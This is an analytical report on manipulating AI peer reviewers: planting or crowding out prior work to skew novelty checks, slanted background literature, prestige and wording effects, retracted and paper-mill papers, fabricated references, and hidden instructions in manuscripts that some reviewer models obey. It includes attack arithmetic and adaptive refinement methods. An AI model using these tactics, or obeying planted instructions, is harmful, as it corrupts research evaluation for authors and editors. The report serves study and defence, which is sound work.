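Searches often miss prior work. For a set of ICLR 2025 submissions, the top 30 results from Liu and colleagues' retriever contained on average 33% of the works relevant to judging novelty, and the older retrievers they tested did worse. The search that Phan and colleagues used found 34% of the works that reviewers had cited. An author who wants to hide prior work therefore might not need to plant documents, because giving a known method an unfamiliar name could be enough.

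### Two directions of attack

An attacker can make a rival's manuscript look less novel by planting false prior work or exaggerating what a real earlier paper achieved. Under Shahid and colleagues' rule, one such paper is enough if the search returns it and the model classifies it as matching the manuscript in every facet.

Authors who want their own manuscript to look more novel have to keep every real precedent out of the list. If the highest-ranked precedent is at rank r and the model reads k papers, the author needs

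k + 1 − r

planted papers that rank above it. This pushes out any lower-ranked precedents as well. A precedent at rank 1 takes as many planted papers as the model reads, but real precedents often rank lower than that. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. When they ranked the papers on the same topic by similarity to the disputed one, the named work had a median rank of 8.

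In an invented example, an AI reviewer reads ten retrieved papers for each manuscript. One author submits a method for finding leaks in water pipes from sound recordings. An earlier paper, R, describes the same method and ranks eighth. The other nine differ in some way, for instance by using pressure sensors instead of sound. A rival submits a different manuscript that is new, so all ten papers retrieved for it differ from it in some way.

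| Manuscript and attack | Rank of R | Retrieved papers that match in every facet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's, no attack | 8 | R | Not novel |
| Author's, two planted papers above R | 10 | R | Not novel |
| Author's, three planted papers above R | 11 | None | Novel |
| Rival's, no attack | – | None | Novel |
| Rival's, one false precedent | – | The false precedent | Not novel |

The three papers that push out R could be sound, unremarkable studies of pipe leaks, so a check of their facts would find nothing wrong. The attack on the rival takes only one paper, but that paper must include a false claim.

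The system's design can make it much harder to push out R. A reranker that compares facets should put R first, because R matches in all of them. A planted paper would have to match in every facet too to compete with R, and it would then count against the novelty of the author's own paper. The author would therefore have to push R out earlier, when the system narrows its candidates to the 100 most similar. If R ranks eighth there, the author needs 93 planted papers that rank above it.

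Pushing R out of the results can lower a novelty score based only on similarity, like that of Liu and colleagues, instead of raising it, because a planted paper that outranks R is more similar to the manuscript than R is. The five-query procedure is easier to attack because it keeps only one paper per query. If only one query would have returned R, a single planted paper that ranks higher for that query removes R.

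None of these differences protects the rival, because a false precedent is meant to resemble the manuscript and so does well at every step that favors similar papers.

### Tests that resemble the two attacks

In some of their tests, Liu and Zhai changed the literature much as an attacker might, though they did not simulate one. They added copies or paraphrases of a paper to the collection of earlier work, or spread some of its claims across other papers, and checked whether its novelty score fell. They also removed all the works the paper cited and checked whether its score rose. The table shows how often the score moved in the expected direction for three systems. One measures only the distance to the nearest earlier paper. Another, the AI Scientist's check, has a language model read the search results. Liu and Zhai ran this check with GPT-4o mini on three of the ten research topics.

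| Change to the collection | Nearest-paper distance | AI Scientist's check | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy added | 100% | 70% | 28% |
| Paraphrase added | 99% | 73% | 26% |
| A quarter of the claims added to other papers | 66% | 50% | 24% |
| All cited works removed | 59% | 64% | 23% |

A score that moved at random would move in the expected direction about half the time. RAG-Novelty's score did so less often because it usually did not move at all. With the AI Scientist's check, removing every cited work raised the score of only 64% of papers. Pushing one or two precedents out of the search results would presumably have a weaker effect, although a single close precedent may matter more than dozens of ordinary citations.

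OpenNovelty, a newer system that compares a manuscript's contributions with individual papers and cites its evidence, was far more sensitive. In tests on 100 papers from two topics, it identified every planted copy as prior work, and 96 to 100% of the paraphrases. When Liu and Zhai spread the claims across several papers, it identified planted material in 76 to 78% of cases. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered collections. It judged 98 to 99% of a paper's contributions to be already known when the collection contained an exact copy, and 12% when it didn't.

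A good novelty checker should respond this way to real prior work, but doing so also makes it easier to mislead with false prior work. OpenNovelty compares the contents of papers, so a forged paper with the right contents could mislead it. These tests are a best case for an attacker, though, because they used the manuscript's own text. Someone attacking a rival could write a paraphrase that close only after seeing the manuscript, for example as a preprint.

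A moderate shift in one paper's novelty score might go unnoticed because experts disagree so much. In the expert ratings that Liu and colleagues used, two experts scoring the same idea on a ten-point scale differed by 1.8 points on average and gave the same score only 19.6% of the time.

### What a publication-date cut-off prevents

Besides later work, a publication-date cut-off can keep out the manuscript's own preprint, which would otherwise look like a perfect precedent.

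The cut-off date has to be early enough to keep the paper under review out of the search results. Phan and colleagues allowed any paper published up to the end of the submission year, and the search returned the reviewed paper for 56 to 70% of reviews. Sternlicht and colleagues set their cut-off at March 1, 2025, about six months before the ICLR deadline, and also discarded the manuscript if the search returned it.

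An early cut-off hinders attackers who learn of a rival's manuscript from its preprint more than it hinders authors, because authors can plan ahead. But an attacker could still plant broad claims before the cut-off, hoping they will anticipate someone's work.

A cut-off also depends on reliable dates. A web page can display any date its owner chooses. On arXiv, the date of first posting is harder to fake, but authors can replace a paper's text afterwards. Sternlicht and colleagues also tested a judge that searched arXiv itself. They told it to identify eligible papers by their arXiv identifiers, which encode the month of first posting. A paper posted before the cut-off and rewritten after it would pass this check. A judge that read only the version that existed on the cut-off date would not see the later changes.

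The cut-off can also make a manuscript look more novel than it is. A six-month margin excludes everything published in the half-year before the deadline, which in a fast-moving field may include the paper that shows the manuscript's idea is not new. An attacker who pushed that paper out of the results would create the same false impression.

Papers published after a manuscript may, in general, distort judgements of its novelty less than expected. Liu and Zhai scored manuscripts against later papers and against the most recent earlier ones. No system reliably gave lower novelty scores with the later papers, although some of these had built on the same ideas. This held even when the later papers included work that cited the manuscript. A date cut-off is probably useful mainly because it excludes a few specific documents, such as the manuscript's own preprint and false precedents written in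 response to it.

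## Testing an AI reviewer with slanted background literature

The novelty experiments show that an AI reviewer's verdict on originality can change with the papers it retrieves, but they do not measure the effect on a paper's overall score. The contextual poisoning test by Wang and colleagues seems to be the only published experiment that does.

### The contextual poisoning test

Wang and colleagues randomly selected 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, 25 from each of the four decision categories (oral presentation, spotlight, poster and rejection). They converted the papers to structured text and removed anything that identified the authors. Two models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, scored each paper from 0 to 10.

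In the poisoned conditions, the models received the same manuscript along with summaries of related work. One set of summaries presented the field as flourishing and the other as stagnant. The table shows the mean shift relative to a review without the slanted summaries.

| Background | AI reviewer | Score shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing field | Gemini 2.5 | +0.16 | +0.02 to +0.29 |
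| Flourishing field | GPT 5.1 | +0.03 | −0.11 to +0.16 |
| Stagnant field | Gemini 2.5 | −0.06 | −0.21 to +0.10 |
| Stagnant field | GPT 5.1 | −0.31 | −0.46 to −0.17 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true average shifts that fit the data reasonably well. Two of the four intervals include zero, so the experiment detected no effect in those cases, though it does not rule out a small one.

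Wang and colleagues conclude that neither model stayed neutral, and that Gemini responded mainly to the positive background and GPT to the negative one. GPT's response to the negative background is clear, but the contrast between the models is less certain. Their responses to the positive background differ by 0.13 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.10 if the two errors are independent, so the models may not differ at all.

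In a figure caption, the researchers also describe positive context as "consistently lifting review scores by up to +0.16", though only one of the two models showed a detectable rise. In the preprint that Wang and colleagues posted a month earlier, GPT 5.1's shift was larger, at +0.10, but its interval included zero there too.

Comparing the two slanted conditions with each other is more informative than comparing either with the baseline, because both add text to the input and any effect of the extra text should largely cancel out. Gemini's scores were 0.22 points higher with the flourishing background than with the stagnant one, and GPT's were 0.34 points higher. The paper gives no confidence interval for this difference, and the comparison can't show which background caused it.

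### Correcting for four tests

Running several tests makes a false positive more likely. If none of the four backgrounds had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one test would be significant at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 1.25%.

The interval for Gemini's +0.16 implies a standard error of (0.29 − 0.02) / 3.92, or about 0.07. The shift is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.02. This is not significant after the correction, and the interval at the stricter threshold is about −0.01 to +0.33. A more lenient method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings, would make the result borderline.

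GPT's −0.31 is more than four standard errors from zero and passes easily. So the evidence that slanted background changes scores comes mostly from one model and one direction.

### The other manipulations in the study

Wang and colleagues tested three other manipulations on the same papers and models. For prestige, they added one sentence about where the paper came from to the model's instructions. For wording, they rewrote the key claims to sound cautious, neutral or bold. For the rebuttal, they answered the model's criticisms with a confident reply that contained no new evidence, then asked for a new score. The table gives the shifts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

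| Manipulation | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| World-leading lab | +0.21 (+0.12 to +0.29) | +0.29 (+0.21 to +0.38) |
| Lesser-known institution | −0.85 (−0.97 to −0.74) | −0.59 (−0.70 to −0.47) |
| Cautious wording | −0.52 (−0.62 to −0.41) | −0.26 (−0.35 to −0.17) |
| Neutral wording | −0.03 (−0.11 to +0.05) | −0.07 (−0.15 to +0.01) |
| Bold wording | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02) | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.10) |
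| Rebuttal without evidence | +0.42 (+0.35 to +0.48) | +0.65 (+0.58 to +0.71) |

Most of these shifts are larger than those from the slanted background, and Wang and colleagues call the background effect "subtler". That fits the Gemini results, but for GPT 5.1 the stagnant background lowered scores slightly more than cautious wording did.

Their account of the wording test doesn't quite match the numbers either. They write that bold versions scored nearly the same as the originals and that the models penalise only caution, but GPT 5.1 deducted almost as much for bold wording (0.24) as for cautious wording (0.26).

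The rebuttal had the most uniform effect. No score fell, and most rose (81% according to the paper's text, 89% according to its figure caption). Human reviewers change their scores less often. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that 29.7% of reviews in its data had a different overall score after the rebuttal, mostly by half a point, even though authors could offer real evidence. But Wang and colleagues don't describe a control in which the model scored the paper again without a rebuttal, so part of the rise may come from rescoring alone.

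### Tests on other models

Nobody appears to have repeated the background test on later models. Other researchers have run tests similar to the prestige and wording experiments, with mixed results.

There is good evidence that AI reviewers penalize cautious wording. *Style over Substance?* (Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 submissions to sound more or less confident while keeping the content the same. All six AI reviewers tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the low-confidence versions below the originals. GPT-5.5 also scored the high-confidence versions above the originals, whereas GPT 5.1 had given bold wording lower scores.

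Hedging words are not the only factor, though. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 papers after reading an AI review of each. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, even though the rewrites contained more hedging words. The rewrites also contained more emphatic words, and some added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

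The prestige effect, the largest effect Wang and colleagues found, did not appear in a later test. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave 165 ICLR 2026 papers no affiliations, famous ones or invented modest ones. In that order, Qwen2.5-VL's mean scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and Pixtral Large's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. One possible reason is that Alharbi changed only the affiliations, while Wang and colleagues described the paper's origin in the model's instructions, where an author can't normally write. Another is that Alharbi's models hardly changed their scores in response to anything. When given only the text, they gave clear rejects and clear accepts almost the same mean score, between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers gave the two groups 3.4 and 6.8.

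A single experiment on two models is therefore weak evidence about AI reviewers in general. GPT 5.1's response to a stagnant background might be as robust as the penalty for caution or as fragile as the prestige effect.

### What a real attack would add

The study ran no retriever and planted no document in a corpus, although it presents the experiment as a test of poisoned retrieval. If a planted document with the same effect reached only 70% of reviews, the average shift of −0.31 would shrink to about −0.22.

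The test also exposed the reviewer to slanted literature more heavily than a real attack usually would, because all the summaries leaned the same way. A real search would probably also return sound papers, and sound evidence weakened several of the attacks on question answering.

In other ways the test may understate the danger. The summaries described the state of a whole field, which has no obvious bearing on whether a given paper is good. A flourishing field can make a paper look timely, or redundant in a crowded one. A false precedent for the manuscript's own method would affect judgments of its originality much more clearly.

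The researchers also did not adjust the summaries to see what worked best. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) show how much such adjustment can matter. They changed only a paper's presentation, using the AI reviewer's feedback to choose the next edits over up to eight rounds. On one subset of papers, Claude Sonnet 4's scores rose by 1.53 points, compared with 0.33 for a single rewrite. An attacker who can query the same reviewer privately could refine planted documents the same way.

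One of the most effective edits in that study was rewriting the related-work section to set the paper apart from earlier research. The search kept 49.3% of the revisions that included this edit, compared with 30.8% of all revisions. An author can therefore slant the background literature inside the manuscript, without planting anything.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the immediate shifts are small and call the experiment a practical proxy for retrieval poisoning. They argue that an attacker could slowly corrupt a citation database or a collection of abstracts, and that the cumulative effect could favour or suppress whole lines of research. This is plausible in that a bias in one direction, unlike random error, doesn't cancel out over many papers. But the experiment measured single reviews, so it can't show whether the bias would grow. It would grow only if slanted reviews affected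 which papers get published and those papers then slanted later searches.

### How many papers such a test needs

The estimates here are new arithmetic on the published intervals and don't appear in the study. For each paper, take the difference between its score with the slanted background and its score without. The standard deviation of these differences, s, determines how small an average shift the experiment can detect. With n papers,

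s = √n × (upper limit − lower limit) / (2 × 1.96)

For GPT 5.1 with the stagnant background, this gives 10 × 0.29 / 3.92, or about 0.74 points. The other three intervals give values between 0.69 and 0.79.

The number of papers needed to detect an average shift d at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of success, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

For a shift of 0.1 points and s = 0.74, n is about 430. The lowest and highest estimates of s give about 370 and 490. With 100 papers, the experiment had roughly a one in four chance of detecting a 0.1-point shift, and could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.2 points or more. The two null results are therefore compatible with small real effects.

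The researchers claim that the effect persisted across all four decision categories, but they give no separate figures for each. By the same arithmetic, 25 papers in a category are enough to reliably detect only a shift of about 0.4 points or more, which is larger than any of the four average shifts.

Much of the 0.74 may be ordinary variation between runs. Vasu and colleagues had each model review ten unchanged papers ten times. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of a paper's scores was 0.48, so the difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.48, or 0.68. If GPT 5.1 is similar, averaging five reviews per condition would reduce the papers needed from 430 to about 140, though the total number of reviews would rise from 860 to 1,400.

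Tests of other models would need far more papers. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a standard deviation of 1.24, which would require about 2,400 papers with one review per condition. Yang, Sha and colleagues, however, found standard deviations of only 0.10 to 0.28 for three models, two of which ran on settings that reduce randomness. A pilot that reviews the same unchanged papers repeatedly would be an inexpensive way to set the sample size.

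### When a small shift changes a decision

A drop of 0.3 points changes the decision only for papers that would otherwise have scored less than 0.3 points above the acceptance threshold. The number of such papers depends on how widely the scores are spread. In an invented example, the AI scores of 1,000 papers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5.5, and papers that score at least 6 are accepted.

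| Standard deviation of scores | Accepted without the shift | Accepted after a 0.3-point drop | Share of acceptances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 309 | 212 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 159 | 55 | 65% |

The same drop does proportionally twice as much damage when scores are bunched together, as AI reviewers' scores often are. In the extreme case of Alharbi's models, a 0.3-point drop would exceed the difference between their average scores for clear rejects and clear accepts. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues report mean scores of 8.54, 8.39 and 8.33 for the positive, baseline and negative conditions, which match Gemini's shifts. The baseline mean was 8.39 even though a quarter of the papers were rejects, so the scores had little room to rise.

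Bunched scores can also hide an attack's effect. In *Beyond Imitation*, a reviewing system called AgentReview hardly changed its scores when papers contained injected instructions, probably because it gives nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6. The small change is therefore poor evidence that AgentReview resists such attacks.

The effect on decisions also depends on how close a model's scores are to the line. Vasu and colleagues set the line at 4.5 and counted the papers for which only one of two versions passed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores averaged close to the line, only the confident version passed for 21.0% of papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%, although the mean scores differed by just 0.4 points. With Gemma 3, the difference was 0.5 points, but almost no decisions changed because its scores were far above the line.

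Conferences don't normally accept papers by an AI score alone, and many have a limited number of places. If slanted literature lowered every paper's score by the same amount, a conference that takes the top quarter would choose the same papers. The harm comes when it lowers some papers' scores more than others. In the example with the wider spread, if only one subfield's papers dropped by 0.3 points and the acceptance line stayed at 6, a subfield that submits 200 papers a year would lose about 19 acceptances each year, even if the bias never grew.

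### Design of a fuller test

A fuller test would run a complete AI reviewer, including its search, on a private copy of a literature database to keep forged papers out of the public record. The reviewer would assess each manuscript under four conditions.

| Condition | Documents added to the corpus | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Measures normal reviews and how much they vary |
| Neutral | Accurate papers on the manuscript's topic | Measures the effect of extra documents as such |
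| Planted | The same number of papers, similar in length and style, with a false claim | Measures the effect of the false claim, compared with neutral |
| Direct | None, but the model receives the planted papers in its input | Measures the effect when retrieval is certain |

Without the neutral condition, an experimenter could conclude that the reviewer had believed a false claim when it had only lost a precedent that the added text displaced. The direct condition resembles what Wang and colleagues did. If the direct condition lowered scores and the planted condition didn't, the search step would be protecting the reviewer. If neither lowered scores, the model would be ignoring or rejecting the text. Some systems barely use what they retrieve. One novelty checker gave nearly the same ratings when it was given another paper's search summary.

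The false claims should concern the individual manuscript, with some planted papers meant to raise its score and others to lower it. Part of the test should use an adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises the planted papers after seeing trial reviews. Manuscripts with middling scores would be the most useful, because their scores can move in either direction. The manuscripts should also be newer than the models' training data, so that the data can't include how they were received.

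The experimenters should record how often the search returns a planted paper, whether the review repeats its claim, and how the originality rating, overall score and recommendation change. The overall score is too insensitive to use alone. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), AI reviewers often quoted wrong numbers that the researchers had inserted into papers, but barely lowered the papers' scores. Removing the experiments section and every table lowered a paper's score by only about 6 points out of 100 with Claude Opus, 2.5 with Sonnet and none with Haiku. Opus's reduction is equivalent to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, about twice GPT 5.1's reduction for a stagnant background.

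Test results should also include the full distribution of score changes, not just the mean. One system in *Beyond Imitation* had the smallest mean change under manipulation, but the standard deviation of its changes was 1.85 points.

If a reviewer's score changes but its reasons don't, that would also mean something different from a review that argues a new case. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) describes a way to distinguish the two in experiments that give a model an outside score as guidance. The method labels each point in a review as support for a higher or lower score, then checks whether those points changed or the model merely copied the number. The same labels could show whether a planted claim became one of the reviewer's reasons.

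The most important outcome is the decision to accept or reject the paper. Li and colleagues counted forced "strong accept" verdicts in their backdoor test, but a planted paper will usually have a less extreme effect. Human editors could read the reviews without knowing which condition produced them, then decide whether to accept each paper. Baumann and colleagues describe a similar blind assessment in the NeurIPS 2026 experiment on AI assistance.

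Measuring an attack's effect on acceptance decisions also takes a large sample, because many decisions change by chance. When Vasu and colleagues compared versions of papers written in a more native or less native style of English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave both the same mean score. But 16% of papers passed the acceptance threshold in only one version, split almost evenly between the two. If 16% of decisions changed in a poisoning test, detecting a net loss of five acceptances per 100 papers with 80% power would take about 500 manuscripts. Counting every changed decision as damage from the attack would greatly exaggerate its effect.

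## Retracted, fabricated and manipulated papers already in the literature

The scientific literature already contains many papers that are false, withdrawn or manipulated. Most were not written to influence AI reviewers, but a retriever ranks them by relevance like any other paper, so they can bias a review much as a planted document would.

### Retracted papers

Journals usually leave retracted articles online with a notice, but copies in archives and on preprint servers may not carry it. A model that reads such a copy can identify the paper as retracted only if it recalls the retraction from its training data or checks for one.

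Without web search, language models rarely identify retracted papers as retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open-weight models offline. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023 and asked whether each had been retracted. These articles had attracted unusual attention on social media, so their retractions had a good chance of being mentioned in the models' training data. GPT OSS 120B still failed to identify 82% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%.

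The models had learned something about a few of the cases. All three recognised the same 14 articles, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have agreed on fewer than one. But the reasons they gave were often wrong. Their explanations for "no" answers often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title and abstract, which suggests they had looked for a notice in the text instead of recalling the case.

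Thelwall asked the models the same question about 34,070 valid articles from eight journals, and they rarely called one retracted. Given titles and abstracts, they did so 28 times in about 48,800 usable answers. Given full texts, they did so 55 times in about 49,000, though nearly half of the full-text responses contained no usable answer.

Even this low error rate would make a model's memory a poor filter, because retractions are also rare. In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 papers, 200 of them retracted, a model with the average rates for titles and abstracts would correctly flag about 30 retracted papers, miss the other 170, and wrongly flag about 57 valid ones. The real result would probably be worse, since most retractions get far less attention than the ones Thelwall chose.

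A model can't tell from an article's flaws that a journal has retracted it, either. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 whether articles had clear errors in their methods, it flagged at least 97% of the articles it judged in each journal.

### What a retraction lookup catches

In a live lookup, the system doesn't rely on the model's memory but searches for each retrieved paper's identifier, usually its DOI, in a list of retractions such as the Retraction Watch Database, which anyone can download. If the paper is listed, the system can drop it or put a warning in front of its title.

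Thelwall's data suggests that a warning would work. Three articles in the set of valid papers turned out to be retracted, and their titles began with the word "RETRACTED". Given the full texts, the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine answers. A warning may also be better than removal for judging novelty, because a paper with falsified data can still have been the first to publish an idea.

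The retraction check has to run automatically, because a chatbot with web access may not make it otherwise. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste, and it recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017. When asked for a trustworthy article on an immune-system protein, it recommended a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. Two examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that the problem still existed in October 2026.

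The main weakness of a lookup is that it finds nothing until a paper has been retracted. The second paper was in the literature for about nine years before its retraction. A lookup also misses papers that repeat a retracted finding. Of the immunology paper's 529 citations, 60 came after the retraction, as did 19 of the soy paper's 94. The articles that made those citations have their own identifiers and may be in good standing.

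The lookup can also miss a retraction when it checks a preprint, because the preprint has a different identifier from the journal version and the retraction may not be linked to it.

### An invented disease

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team. They invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would repeat it. Starting in early 2024, they published two blog posts and put two papers on a preprint server. They made the papers easy to recognise as fakes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was made up.

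In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania a relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some chatbots named it when asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Developers normally collect training data months before a model's release, so answers this early probably came from web search. The blog posts may have contributed as much as the preprints.

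The name "bixonimania" helped the hoax because no genuine paper used it, so a search for it could return only the team's own material and nothing that contradicted it. The same could happen with a new term in a manuscript. An AI reviewer might also miss the jokes in the acknowledgements, because some systems read only the abstracts of certain papers.

The hoax then got into a refereed journal. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the preprints as legitimate sources in an article in *Cureus*, a Springer Nature journal, which later retracted the article. Until the retraction, neither a rule against using preprints, like AAAI-26's, nor a retraction lookup would have excluded it.

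The preprint server has since removed both papers, and the hoax now has its own Wikipedia page. A search for the disease today should mostly find accounts of the experiment, a kind of correction that less famous fabrications don't get.

### Paper mills

Most fabricated papers come from paper mills. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack et al., 2025) describes these as commercial "editing services" that mass-produce fake publications with the help of AI and sell them to students, scientists and physicians who need publications for their careers. Customers want the papers published in proper journals, so the papers reach retrieval systems through the same databases as honest work.

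Nobody knows exactly how many such papers exist. A study in *The BMJ* screened 2.6 million cancer papers from the past 25 years for wording typical of known paper-mill products and flagged more than 250,000 (reported by Lacsina in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*, July 2026). The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 16% by 2022, and molecular cancer biology was among the worst-affected fields.

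A flag is not proof of fraud. In tests, the tool recognised about 91% of known paper-mill papers, but the estimate also depends on how often it flags honest ones. If f is that rate and p is the true share of paper-mill papers, then

flagged share = 0.91p + f(1 − p)

The tool flagged about 9.6% of all the papers. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest papers, the true share of paper-mill papers is also about 9.6%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true share falls to about 5.4%. These two error rates are hypothetical, but they show that the true share could be well below the share flagged.

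Even the lower estimates would matter to an AI reviewer. Suppose it reads ten random cancer papers from 2022, and half of the 16% flagged are really from paper mills. The chance that at least one of the ten came from a paper mill would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. A search doesn't pick papers at random, so the true figure could be higher or lower, depending on the topic.

According to a report in *Nature* that Lacsina mentions, suspected paper-mill articles on cancer attract significantly more citations than legitimate ones. The United Nations University's system can sort by citation count, which might therefore move such articles up the list.

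Peer-reviewed systematic reviews don't reliably exclude fake papers. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* classed 17 of 299 systematic reviews as heavily contaminated because each cited at least three paper-mill articles. One cited 13 that journals had already retracted. An AI reviewer that retrieves a contaminated systematic review gets the false findings from a source that looks more trustworthy, even if it never retrieves the fake papers themselves.

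A paper-mill article, like a forged link in a knowledge graph, could make a manuscript's claim look better supported or less novel to an AI reviewer. No published experiment seems to have measured either effect.

### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, which end up in published papers when authors don't check them. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported an audit of such references in a letter in *The Lancet*. They scanned 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 from PubMed Central, a free full-text archive.

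CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes software that checked each reference by retrieving the record for its identifier and comparing that record with the title and other details in the reference. The software passed mismatches through several filters, then searched for the cited work in four databases. A reference counted as fabricated if none of them had the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong. The system's precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it classified as fabricated probably was not.

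The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose quickly:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have come out. Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills and changes in which journals the archive covers as possible causes. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. In one cancer paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. A retraction lookup would therefore have missed nearly all of them.

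A retriever can return a paper that cites a nonexistent study, although it can't return the study itself. If the paper cites three trials as evidence that a drug is effective, and two of them never took place, an AI reviewer may accept the claim because it appears to have sources.

Invented references can also distort citation data. Citation databases often use DOIs to match references to papers, and an invented reference may carry the DOI of something else. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 citations in mental health research. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of the 35, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A database that relied on the DOI alone would credit each of these articles with a false citation and record a connection between two unrelated subjects.

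So far, fabricated references should have little effect on most rankings. The 4,046 found were about one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references checked in the audit. Citation data already contain larger errors from other causes. In one public dataset, according to *uCite*, a single paper appears to cite 1,645 others, and 933 of those links are unreliable. A few false citations could still matter in a small field, where a paper with five citations may rank above one with three.

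### Hidden instructions in published papers

Some authors put instructions for AI reviewers in their manuscripts, in type too small or too pale for people to notice. Wang and colleagues recount that such instructions were discovered in mid-2025 in 17 computer science preprints by authors from 14 institutions. ICLR 2026 classified the practice as research misconduct.

Hidden instructions have since turned up in journals. In November, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported a case in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, has retracted the paper and said that phrases asking for a positive review breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

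Retraction Watch also describes a preprint in which Nick Brown, a researcher who investigates problem papers, found an instruction inside a figure. The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph. The journal version doesn't contain the instruction, but an AI reviewer that retrieved the preprint could still read it.

These instructions can work very well on a submitted paper, depending on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR with and without a hidden request for a positive review. They used a doctored font that showed people a harmless notice while the software read the instruction. The table shows the results of five models on ICLR 2025 papers. The last two columns cover only papers the model scored below 8 without the instruction.

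| Model | Papers scored below 8 without the instruction | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.8% | 75.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% |

The difference between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 is large, but the two models gave the papers very different initial scores. Gemini scored so generously that only about 40 papers were below 8. ICLR's scale also has no 7, so a paper at 6 needs only one step to reach 8. GPT-5.4 gave most papers low scores, and some of its few increases may be ordinary variation between runs.

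The results also varied between conferences. GPT-4o mini raised the scores of 96.4% of the low-scored NeurIPS 2022 papers, compared with 25.8% of the low-scored ICLR 2025 papers. With Gemini 3 Flash on ICLR 2023 papers, the instruction worked best when placed at the end of the paper, where it raised 91.1% of the low scores.

In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the increase by having models rate eight aspects of 1,136 papers from 1 to 10. The papers came from ICLR and F1000Research, a publishing platform that covers many sciences. A hidden instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's eight ratings by a total of 14.14 points, or about 1.8 points each, and GPT-4o's by about 0.8 points each. Wang and colleagues' slanted background shifted GPT 5.1's score by only 0.31 points. The models and papers differ, but a direct order in the manuscript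 seems to affect scores much more than biased literature does, at least for models that obey it.

The instructions mostly worked by reducing criticism. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reviews had 2.6 fewer negative comments and 1.1 more positive ones. An editor might find such a review mild but not suspicious.

### Finding the hidden text

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector as part of their benchmark, PaperGuard. It splits a paper into short passages and figures and computes an embedding for each. It compares these with the embeddings of known hidden instructions and selects the closest matches. A language model reads each match and classifies it as either a real instruction to a reviewer or only a discussion of one. This last step matters because papers about AI security often quote such instructions.

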